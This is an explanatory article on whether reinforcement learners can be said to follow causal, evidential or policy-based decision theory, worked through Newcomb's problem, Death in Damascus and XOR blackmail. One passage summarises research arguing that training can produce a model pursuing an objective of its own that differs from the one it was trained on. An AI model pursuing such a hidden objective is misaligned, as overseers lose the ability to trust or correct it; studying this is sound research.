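# Whether a learning algorithm can be said to follow a particular decision theory

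## The decision problems, the decision theories and the learners

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Both subjects concern agents that try to maximise some quantity, which raises the question of which decision theory, if any, a given learning algorithm follows.

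For most choices, it hardly matters which decision theory an agent follows, because the main theories agree. They disagree when an agent's choice is evidence about something the choice does not cause, such as a prediction that somebody has already made about it. People seldom face clean cases of this, but software could face them more often. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) points out that such situations are easy to set up for a program whose source code can be copied.

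### Four decision problems

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the player's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the guess was one-boxing. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use these amounts and stipulate that the predictor is highly reliable.

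People who favour one-boxing point out that one-boxers almost always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. People who favour two-boxing answer that the money is already in the box or it isn't. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* develops the two-boxers' argument with an imagined friend who has seen inside the opaque box and signals which choice would pay better. The friend signals "both" whether the box is empty or full, so a player who knows this can follow the advice without having the friend. Two-boxers respond to the one-boxers' greater winnings by saying that people who found an empty box never had a chance at the million. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years without settling it.

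In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent plays against a duplicate of itself. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) uses payoffs of 1 point each if both players cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Each player chooses alone and cannot affect the other's choice, but two copies reading the same instructions will tend to choose alike.

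In Death in Damascus, the predictor is Death, who will come tomorrow for a traveller in Damascus. The traveller can stay there or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already decided to visit the city where it expects the traveller to be. Once the traveller becomes convinced that they will choose one city, they have a strong reason to choose the other.

In the smoking lesion problem, some people carry a gene (a lesion in the version that gave the problem its name) that makes them both want to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Unlike in reality, smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers, but abstaining would not lower anyone's risk.

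### Three ways to score a choice

Write U for utility, the measure of how much the agent values an outcome, and E for an expected value, meaning an average weighted by probability. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Then:

- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the action a with the highest E[U | do(a)].
- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the action a with the highest E[U | a].
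- Policy optimisation: before observing anything, choose the policy π with the highest E[U | π].

E[U | a] is the ordinary conditional expectation, the average utility across the cases in which the agent does a. The "do" in CDT's formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Oesterheld explains it as setting the action from outside the causal model. In the smoking case, a doctor who learns that a patient smokes has reason to suspect the gene, but a doctor who forces a randomly chosen patient to smoke learns nothing about that patient's genes. E[U | do(smoke)] is the expected utility when smoking is forced in this way. The calculation removes the links from the action's usual causes, leaves the probability of everything that came before the action unchanged, and includes the action's consequences.

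In the third formula, the bar means "with the policy set to π". The expectation covers every effect of having the policy, including what other people do because they have worked out what it is. A full box can therefore count as an effect of a one-boxing policy, but the gene doesn't count as an effect of a smoking policy, because no policy causes anyone to have the gene.

In ordinary cases the causal and evidential formulas give the same number. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who expects to pass an exam with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. If she studies, she misses out on fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she does not study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. CDT and EDT both use these probabilities,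 because studying causes the better odds, and so both recommend studying.

Now take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, and let utility be money. EDT uses the probability of a full box given each choice:

> E[U | one-box] = 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
>
> E[U | two-box] = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So a player who follows EDT takes one box. For CDT, let p be the player's probability that the million is in the opaque box. Forcing the choice from outside does not alter what the predictor did earlier, so p is the same on both lines:

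> E[U | do(one-box)] = p × $1,000,000
>
> E[U | do(two-box)] = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing for every value of p. A player who feels sure of one-boxing will set p at 0.9 and compare $900,000 with $901,000, while one who feels sure of two-boxing will set it at 0.1 and compare $100,000 with $101,000. The predictor's reliability affects how much the player expects to receive, but not which choice has the higher expected payoff.

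In policy optimisation, a policy that one-boxes with probability q has an expected payoff of q × $900,000 + (1 − q) × $101,000, which is $101,000 + $799,000 × q. This increases with q, so the best policy always takes one box and has an expected payoff of $900,000.

EDT and policy optimisation agree here, so they are easy to confuse, but they disagree on the smoking lesion. The textbook chapter gives smoking without cancer a utility of 1, neither smoking nor cancer 0, both together −9, and cancer without smoking −10. Suppose the agent believes that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers get cancer. Then smoking has an evidential expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining has 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so abstaining is better under EDT. Under CDT, smoking is better by 1 because it does not change the chance of cancer, and policy optimisation favours smoking for the same reason.

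Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic smoker has already noticed the craving. The craving is the evidence of the gene, and giving in to it adds no further evidence, so the two conditional probabilities become equal and EDT permits smoking. If this reply works, EDT's recommendations depend heavily on what the agent has already observed, and anyone who calls a learner "evidential" has to say what it conditions on.

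In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whichever move the copy makes, so CDT recommends defecting. If the copy is certain to make the same move, cooperating earns 1 point and defecting earns 0, so EDT recommends cooperating. With an 80% chance that the other player makes the same move, EDT still recommends cooperating, because cooperating is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. EDT favors cooperating whenever that chance is above 75%.

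In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) score survival in Death in Damascus as 10 and death as 0. Death visits each city with the same probability that the traveller's policy assigns to it, so a traveller who stays in Damascus with probability p survives with probability 2p(1 − p). The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives a one-half chance of survival and an expected score of 5. A traveller who always chooses the same city scores 0. The table lists all the verdicts.

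| Problem | CDT | EDT | Policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 90% predictor | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Death in Damascus | No stable choice of city | Indifferent, if Death predicts both choices equally well | Toss a fair coin |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless the craving already reveals the gene | Smoke |

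Two newer theories also evaluate more than a single act. Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates each possible output of the agent's decision rule by its results wherever that rule is run or predicted, so it treats a copy's move and a predictor's forecast as changing with the agent's choice. Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates the rule in a similar way, but it picks a whole plan, from observations to actions, by how good the plan looks before the agent observes anything.

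Some philosophers distinguish a decision from the act it selects, and hold that a rational decision must be ratifiable, meaning that the act must still look best to someone who knows they have made that decision. Bell and colleagues apply this idea to learning algorithms by treating the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. One-boxing fails the test because a committed one-boxer is probably looking at a full box and would get $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxing passes because a committed two-boxer is probably looking at an empty box and would get $1,000 less by taking only that box. In Death in Damascus, only the policy of tossing a fair coin passes. The best policy is therefore ratifiable in Death in Damascus but not in Newcomb's problem, and philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiability.

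### Three kinds of learner

In the usual description of reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The standard theory assumes that the environment does not depend on the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that policy-dependent environments challenge this assumption.

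Q-learning is the standard example of a value-based learner, one that estimates how much reward each action brings and favours the action with the highest estimate. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, and after each step it changes one of them:

> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The bracket is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the earlier estimate. If Newcomb's problem is repeated in separate rounds, each round ends after one choice, so the γ term drops out and Q(one-box) becomes a running average of what one-boxing has paid. If Q(one-box) starts at 0 and η = 0.1, a full box moves it to $100,000, a second full box moves it to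 $190,000, and an empty one then lowers it to $171,000. The learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but occasionally takes one at random to keep both estimates up to date.

A policy-gradient learner does not need such estimates. After each round, it adjusts the parameters θ of its policy, such as the weights of a neural network, so that actions followed by above-average reward become more probable and actions followed by below-average reward become less probable. For a single-step problem the rule is θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(a), where η is the learning rate, b is a baseline, often the average reward, and the gradient ∇ log π(a) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more probable. A learner that one-boxes half the time against the 90% predictor averages $500,500 a round. If it one-boxes and finds the million, the reward is $499,500 above average and the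 update makes one-boxing more probable. If it two-boxes and finds the million, the reward is $500,500 above average and the update makes two-boxing more probable. How the policy changes over thousands of rounds depends on how often each outcome occurs, which depends on what the predictor knows.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in. After every observation it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the revised beliefs, including the reward it can expect from knowing more later. Murphy illustrates this with slot machines that pay either 1 or 0. Under a uniform prior, after w wins and l losses on a machine, the learner puts the chance of winning next time at (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), so nine wins in ten tries give 10/12, or about 83%. Exact planning of this kind soon takes too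 much computation, because the number of possible states of belief grows very quickly. A common shortcut, Thompson sampling, draws one environment at random from the current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. A Bayesian learner's choice in Newcomb's problem depends partly on which environments its designer put in the prior.

### Causal or evidential?

None of these three procedures is explicitly causal or evidential. The Q-learning update contains no intervention term, do(a), and the policy-gradient rule has no step that evaluates what an action is evidence of. Informed people have nevertheless applied both labels to reinforcement learning.

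On the evidential side, Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, showed that an agent that repeats whatever has worked well before ends up following EDT. He offered this result as a guide to how simple AI systems behave in Newcomb-like problems. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) had already reported that unmodified reinforcement learning agents playing Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the "maximum expected utility solution". That label is ambiguous, since CDT also maximises an expected utility. But the paper treats CDT as a source of techniques yet to be combined with learning algorithms, which makes sense only if the algorithms are not already causal.

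Bell and colleagues proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which in their version of Newcomb's problem means two-boxing, as causal decision theory (CDT) recommends. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Language models can be utility maximising agents* concluded that training a reward predictor while the agent tries out every action tends to produce "pretty CDT-ish behavior" in such problems. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory after policy-gradient training on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself.

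Oesterheld wrote the 2018 note and co-wrote the 2021 proof with three others. Between the two, Oesterheld left to future research the question of which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms.

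## What the claim says and which part of the system it describes

Two people can agree about every line of a learner's code and still disagree about whether it follows CDT, because the claim has at least three readings:

- Criterion: CDT is the standard by which the learner's choices count as right or wrong.
- Procedure: the learner calculates causal expected utilities, E[U | do(a)], and takes the action with the highest one.
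- Behavioural match: over a stated class of problems, the learner chooses what CDT recommends, however it arrives at the choice.

A learner can satisfy one of these and fail the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

### Standards and procedures

Moral philosophers distinguished criterion from procedure while arguing about act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative would do more good. *Act-utilitarianism* (Bales, 1971) defended the theory against critics who thought it unworkable. *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales, 1973) describes one of their cases, in which a bystander calmly compares the benefits of helping and not helping a drowning person, and so in effect chooses not to help. Another objection is a regress. An agent choosing between A and B could also stop to calculate, which is a third act, C. Calculating whether to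 do C would be a fourth act, D, and so on without end. Bales replied that these arguments confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. A rescue can be right because of the good it does even if the rescuer calculated nothing.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, gave the two ideas separate names. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever people choose, they should try to work out which act that is and then do it. Someone can accept the objective view and reject the subjective one. Railton's examples include a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise. In a more extreme one, an all-knowing demon punishes humanity to the extent that people fail to use a Kantian morality.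 Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. Railton denies that this refutes the objective view, because whether a theory is true and whether people should accept it are different questions.

Newcomb's predictor is less extreme than this demon, but it also rewards people for how they are disposed to choose. Suppose a designer who accepts CDT has to write a program to play Newcomb's problem tomorrow. The predictor will inspect the program tonight and is right 90% of the time. The expected payoff is $900,000 from installing a one-boxing program and $101,000 from installing a two-boxing program. The installation causes the difference, so CDT recommends installing the one-boxing program. But by the time the program plays, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Taking only one box then forgoes $1,000,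 so CDT counts the program's choice as a mistake even though it recommended installing the program.

Railton accepts a similar verdict in ethics. In his example, Juan pays for an extra trip to see his unhappy wife, although the fare would do more good if given to a charity that digs wells. By Railton's standard, Juan acts wrongly. But if he were the kind of man who would have sent the money, he might do less good over his whole life, so he may still have the character he ought to have.

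A criterion claim therefore has to specify what the criterion evaluates. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the choice of what to evaluate with the design of an experiment. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the player's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, players whose theory recommends one-boxing earn far more. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that people who care about causal effects can disagree about Newcomb's problem without disagreeing about expected utility, because they vary different things.

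A variant of Newcomb's problem distinguishes Greene's second experiment from EDT. In this variant, the player sees whether the million is there before choosing. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since the player already knows what they contain, and people who follow either theory tend to end up poor. A theory chosen for how well its users do would still recommend taking one box.

### Whether a learner can have a criterion

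There is a good case that a learning algorithm can't be said to follow a particular decision theory. A decision theory, taken as a standard of rightness, applies to an act regardless of what performs it. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory (CDT) ranks two-boxing above one-boxing whether the choice is made by a philosopher, a Q-learner or a coin toss. On this view, saying that CDT is the standard for a particular learner expresses an opinion about rationality and doesn't describe the learner, so no experiment on the learner could count for or against it.

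The opposing case starts from Railton's account of people who hold a standard without consulting it. A tennis player obsessed with winning finds that the obsession spoils his game. He learns to become absorbed in playing and wins more often. He no longer thinks about winning during a match, but he would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse. Winning is still his standard, because he keeps his habits only if they help him win.

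Training similarly tends to move a learner towards policies that would collect more reward, so the policy it ends up with depends on how much reward that policy collects. One could then attribute a criterion to the training process as a whole, even if the policy itself does not deliberate.

Even if this second answer is right, it establishes much less than people usually mean by "causal". "Collect more reward" is neither CDT's standard nor EDT's. Supporters of both theories agree that one-boxers collect more in Newcomb's problem. The criterion is specifically causal only if something in the system scores actions by E[U | do(a)], or if the system endorses CDT. A language model can endorse CDT in words, as Kimi K2.6 did when it named CDT as the correct theory, but its choices may not match them.

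### Matching CDT without calculating anything

The difference between procedure and behavioural match resembles an old dispute over whether an economist who says that a shopper maximises expected utility is describing the shopper's mind or summarising the shopper's purchases. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) call the two positions mentalism and behaviourism. Mentalists hold that the beliefs and preferences in the theory are real, as electrons are, while behaviourists hold that they only redescribe what people do, so two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. A behaviourist would say that "this learner follows CDT" means only that the learner's behaviour matches CDT.

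A very simple program shows what a mentalist thinks this leaves out. The program contains a table with three entries:

| Name of the problem | Output |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 90% predictor | Take both boxes |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | Defect |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke |

The lookup table takes the name of a problem and returns the output listed beside it. Its outputs match CDT's on all three of these problems. But it has no probabilities, utilities or model of what causes what, so it doesn't follow CDT in the procedural sense.

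In a modified version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor watches the player choose and only then fills the box, filling it correctly 90% of the time. The choice now affects the contents, so E[U | do(one-box)] is $900,000 and E[U | do(two-box)] is $101,000. A program that calculates these values from a correct description will switch to one box. The table has no entry for the new problem, and if someone files it under "Newcomb's problem", the program that uses the table will take both boxes. Its author could add a fourth row for this version, but there will always be other problems that the table doesn't cover.

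Conversely, a program can follow CDT's procedure and still seem to depart from its recommendations. For example, a program might face the original Newcomb's problem with a causal model in which its choice determines what is in the box. It will calculate $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, and take one box. An observer who knows that the prediction came first will say that this choice doesn't match CDT. Whether the observer is right depends on whose causal model counts. CDT normally evaluates a choice by the agent's own beliefs, and by those beliefs the program chose well. So anyone who claims that a learner's behaviour matches CDT has to say whether CDT's recommendation is based on the learner's causal model or the true one.

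Dietrich and List defend mentalism by separating the evidence for a theory from its content. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were the only evidence about an agent, a theory of the agent could describe more than its choices. They add that better instruments often make more evidence available. This argument is stronger for software than for people, since anyone can read the Q-learning update and see that it contains no causal calculation. It is harder to find out what a large neural network calculates, but the question still has an answer.

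Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mentalist interpretation for describing agents but thinks the behaviourist one is indispensable for telling them what to do. Claims about learners are usually descriptions, so Okasha's position supports asking about the learner's procedure. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends a behavioural interpretation of preference even for people who want to explain choices psychologically. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that recent philosophical defences of the behaviourist programme fail.

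*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a more awkward objection for mentalists. Many mentalists define a mental state by its function, and the paper argues that hypotheses about such states reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If so, "it calculates causal expected utilities" might mean only that the learner would match CDT over an enormous class of problems. The three-row table would still fail because it doesn't match CDT outside its three problems, but a table with a row for every possible problem would pass. For software, one can avoid this result by making the claim about the steps the program carries out, not just its inputs and outputs.

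It is easier to show that a learner's behaviour matches a decision theory than to show that the learner uses the theory's procedure, but a match is only as informative as the class of problems it covers. Studying for the exam matches both CDT and EDT, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. In Death in Damascus, a learner's behaviour can't be said to match CDT until someone specifies a version of CDT. *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019) makes the more general point that CDT and EDT are names for clusters of approaches. Each has several attempted formalisations, and it isn't clear how far these agree.

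### Four parts of a learning system

Even once the reading is settled, "the learner" could refer to any of four things. The training objective is the quantity training is supposed to increase, such as average reward per round. The update rule is the procedure that changes the learner after each round. The source of reward is whatever produces the number the learner receives, such as a counter in a game, a person or another program. The trained policy is what acts once training has stopped.

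These parts can fit different decision theories in a single system. Suppose a Q-learner plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor that knows its habits but can't foresee its occasional random choices. If the learner habitually two-boxes, so that the million is there 10% of the time whatever it does in a given round, its estimates will settle near $100,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

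If training stops there, the trained policy consists of two stored numbers and an instruction to pick the larger. It takes both boxes, so it matches CDT on this problem, but it's a lookup table that calculates nothing about causes. The update rule didn't either; it only kept running averages. One-boxing would score higher on the training objective, because a learner that habitually one-boxed would average about $900,000. So the claim that this system "is CDT" is true only of the trained policy's choices.

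The source of reward can have its own decision theory. Oesterheld considers an overseer who scores an agent's action by estimating how much utility it produced. The overseer can use the ordinary conditional expectation, E[U | a], or the causal one, E[U | do(a)], and the agent can use either when it tries to maximise its score. The system then contains two decision theories, and which one its behaviour follows depends on what the overseer observes.

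Once the agent has acted, supporters of CDT and EDT agree that E[U | a] is the more accurate estimate of how much utility resulted. But an agent that maximises this estimate may learn to choose as EDT recommends. An overseer who believes in CDT therefore has to choose between scoring the agent with an estimate they think is inaccurate and giving it an incentive they think is misguided.

The trained policy also needs separate treatment because its objective may differ from the one used in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019), argued that training can produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches for actions that serve some objective. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. The paper's argument was theoretical,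 and it supplied much of the vocabulary for later work on trained models with aims of their own.

The same gap can exist between decision theories. Suppose two neural networks are trained only on problems like the exam, where studying actually causes the better odds. The first learns to calculate E[U | a] and the second learns to calculate E[U | do(a)]. They make the same choices and receive the same rewards throughout training, so the rewards don't favor either network. When they first face Newcomb's problem, the first takes one box and the second takes both. Nobody could have predicted which choice a network would make from the objective or the update rule, so researchers also test trained models directly.

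### An exchange about two different things

In August 2019, in the comments under Finnveden's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy wrote that reinforcement learning looks like CDT. Finnveden replied that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without building a model of the world, finds the EDT policy in most or all situations. Both expected a learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly to end up taking one box, even though their claims seem to contradict each other.

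Kosoy said "CDT" because of the form of the learner's world model. In that model, past actions and observations influence what the agent observes now, but "there is no causal origin to the actions". The agent sets them, as do(a) sets the action in CDT's formula. Kosoy was describing a procedure, while Finnveden was describing the choices that training produces.

Both descriptions can be true of similar learners because a learned model may misrepresent what causes what. Kosoy began by objecting that decision theorists assume a world model and then ask what to choose, whereas a realistic agent also has to learn the model. After enough rounds in which one-boxing coincides with finding a million, the agent's model will represent taking one box as the cause of the money. A causal calculation on that model favors taking one box. The agent is then like the program with the mistaken causal model,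 except that it learned the mistake from experience.

How much we can infer from one-boxing also depends on the predictor. In a later comment, Kosoy expected the agent to settle on one-boxing against a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices, but on two-boxing against one that reads only the agent's source code. The second prediction limits Kosoy's opening remark that any reinforcement learning algorithm will converge to one-boxing.

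If the predictor learns from past choices, one-boxing is no evidence for EDT over CDT. In the simplest case, the predictor fills the box whenever the player took one box in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and causes an extra $1,000,000 in the next round, which is worth γ × $1,000,000 today, where γ is the discount factor. This pays if γ is greater than 0.001, so an agent that follows CDT with full knowledge of the causes will also one-box, unless it cares almost nothing about the next round.

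Another commenter, Abram Demski, asked about an agent that discounts the future so steeply that the immediate $1,000 matters more than later rewards. Kosoy replied that such an agent should take both boxes. Demski objected that a predictor that could reason about the agent before the first round would already reward a predictable one-boxer. They were again picturing different environments. In Kosoy's, the agent can influence only later predictions, whereas in Demski's, its way of thinking influences the first.

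Kosoy's learner and Finnveden's differ on a problem called XOR blackmail. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 in exactly two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. Owners who get the letter and pay turn out to have no termites, so EDT recommends paying, but CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

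Refusing is also the better policy. An owner who always refuses loses an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. An owner who always pays has the same average loss from termites and also pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases without them, for an average total of $10,990.

If model-free learning finds the EDT policy here, as Finnveden's claim suggests, the learner will pay. Kosoy proposed a different learner, which uses incomplete models and judges each by the payoff it guarantees. In one such model, termites come 1% of the time whatever the owner does, so refusing guarantees an average loss of at most $10,000. In another, paying prevents termites, which fits everything the owner has observed. But this model doesn't specify how often a letter will arrive, so it can't rule out losing $1,000,000 each time. The learner relies on the better guarantee and refuses to pay. Kosoy thought that ordinary reinforcement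 learning guarantees little in this problem, so even here the two commenters were making predictions about different algorithms.

### A template for a complete claim

Most of the confusion in that exchange would have been avoided if each claim had specified the part of the system, the reading, the class of environments, and whether it concerned the learner's eventual behaviour or its behaviour along the way.

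The last of these is easy to forget. Suppose a Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.1 and starts with both estimates at 0. It tries two-boxing first and finds the opaque box empty. Its estimate for two-boxing rises to $100, now the higher of the two, so it keeps taking both boxes. If it acts at random in one round out of ten, choosing each option with equal probability, it will take about twenty rounds on average to try one-boxing. Until then, its choices match CDT only because it happened to try two-boxing first.

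"Eventually" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the limit as the number of rounds grows with γ fixed, or to the limit as γ approaches 1, so that the agent cares about an ever longer future. Kosoy means the second. With γ fixed, an agent that mostly cares about the next thousand years gains little from behaving well a million years from now.

Here is how three claims fill in the template.

| | Kosoy | Finnveden | Bell and colleagues |
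|---|---|---|---|
| Part | World model that the policy uses | Policy that model-free training produces | Policy that value-based training produces |
| Reading | Procedure: actions have no causes in the model | Match with EDT | Match with a ratifiable policy |
| Environments | Not restricted | "Most/all situations" | Newcomb-like decision processes |
| Limit or transient | Throughout | Apparently the limit | The limit, if the learner settles |

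The phrase "Q-learning is causal" fills in none of these rows. A complete version would be: "If a Q-learner repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor who knows its policy but not its random trials, it can settle only on taking both boxes, as CDT recommends." One could prove this claim or refute it with a single counterexample.

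## Writing down the environment and what the predictor reads

The claim that a Q-learner can settle only on two-boxing holds only if the predictor can't foresee the learner's random trials. If the predictor can foresee them, the same Q-learner will learn to take one box. Both environments are called "Newcomb's problem", so the name alone isn't enough to work out what the learner will do or which decision theory its choices will match.

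### Environments in which CDT and EDT cannot differ

Most reinforcement learning takes place in a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance. The probability of a whole history is then a product with two factors for each step:

> π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

T is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The policy appears only in the factor π(a | s), so it affects the world only by making some actions more likely than others.

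*Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015) proposed a formal setting that linked the two. The researcher Paul Christiano objected that CDT and EDT could not differ in it. If the policy matters only through the agent's actions, and the actions matter only through what they cause, then conditioning on an action is the same as intervening to set it, so E[U | a] equals E[U | do(a)] and both theories recommend the same choice.

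Christiano suggested that an agent that forgets might be an exception. A driver who can't remember how many junctions they have passed can learn something about where they are from their own policy. If they always turn off at the first junction, they must be at the first one now. Their choice of policy then affects both what happens next and what they should believe about the present.

The post's author replied that the setting was broader than Christiano supposed. Its model gave the probability of each history given the policy, and these probabilities could include correlations that no action causes. Christiano agreed. He had assumed a model that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so the two had disagreed about which environments the notation covered.

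### Letting the environment depend on the policy

Bell and colleagues illustrate the broader kind of environment with a self-driving car that can drive carefully or aggressively. Suppose it picks a style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. Careful days go better, because the drop in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. The manufacturer then sells many cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys now take much longer than on the earlier careful days, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

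To describe such cases, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomb-like decision process. Like an MDP, it has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition rule T, a bounded reward rule R and a discount factor γ. The only difference is that both rules can also depend on the policy:

> Markov decision process: T(s, a) and R(s, a, s′)
>
> Newcomb-like decision process: T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π)

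The rules must specify what happens even for actions that the policy never takes, so that we can work out what a committed one-boxer would get by taking both boxes just once. Ratifiability requires comparing that payoff with what it gets by taking one box.

The definition doesn't require anyone to respond rationally to the policy. In game theory, the other players choose their best response, but people who meet a self-driving car may misjudge the risk of a crash or have only a rough idea of how the car behaves. Bell and colleagues also expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomb-like, since most of a car's surroundings respond to its actions rather than its policy.

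Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state, two actions and these rewards:

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 |

Taking both boxes gives 5 more reward in either column. To define an environment, we must also specify how the prediction depends on the player.

### The same rewards with two predictors

Suppose first that the predictor is action-reading. Its prediction matches the action actually taken with probability α, whichever action that is. The average rewards are:

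> One-boxing: α × 10 + (1 − α) × 0 = 10α
>
> Two-boxing: α × 5 + (1 − α) × 15 = 15 − 10α

One-boxing and two-boxing have the same average payoff when the predictor's accuracy, α, is 0.75. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 6. At 0.6, one-boxing averages 6 and two-boxing 9. An ordinary value-based learner will therefore come to favour one-boxing when α is above 0.75. This threshold depends on the payoffs. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, it is 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

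Bell and colleagues note in a footnote that this version is an ordinary MDP. Once the action and α are fixed, the policy has no further effect on the reward. But the MDP doesn't specify whether the predictor fills the box before or after the choice, and CDT's recommendation depends on the order. So one-boxing here could match either theory.

Now suppose that the predictor is policy-reading. It knows the probability p with which the player takes one box, and it predicts one-boxing with that same probability, independently of the action the player then draws. The box is equally likely to be full whichever action comes up:

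> One-boxing: 10p
>
> Two-boxing: 10p + 5

For any fixed p, two-boxing earns 5 more on average than one-boxing. Yet the policy's average reward is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which rises from 5 for a player who always takes both boxes to 10 for one who always takes one. No MDP with a single state can reproduce these rewards, because the average reward for the same action changes with p.

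It's tempting to put this difference down to accuracy, since many versions of Newcomb's problem have a fallible predictor. But a policy-reading predictor can be fallible too. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses one that predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). At α = 0.9 this comes to 0.8p + 0.1, which gives the following average rewards:

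| | Action-reading, 90% accurate | Policy-reading, 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, for a player who does it with probability p | 9 | 8p + 1 |
| Two-boxing, for the same player | 6 | 8p + 6 |
| A player who always takes one box | 9 | 9 |
| A player who always takes both boxes | 6 | 6 |

Players who never vary their choice earn the same against both predictors, so they can't tell from their winnings which one they face. The payoffs differ only when a player departs from their usual choice. A habitual two-boxer who tries one box for a single round earns 9 on average against the action-reading predictor but only 1 against the policy-reading one. Learners depend on such trials to find out what the other action yields.

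### Which predictor is more realistic

Bell and colleagues consider the policy-reading predictor more realistic for AI. A fixed accuracy α assumes that the player can't randomise unpredictably. If the player chooses by tossing a coin that nobody can predict, the predictor will be right half of the time, so its accuracy depends on the policy. Software can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone who has its source code may be able to work out its action probabilities without knowing which action it will take.

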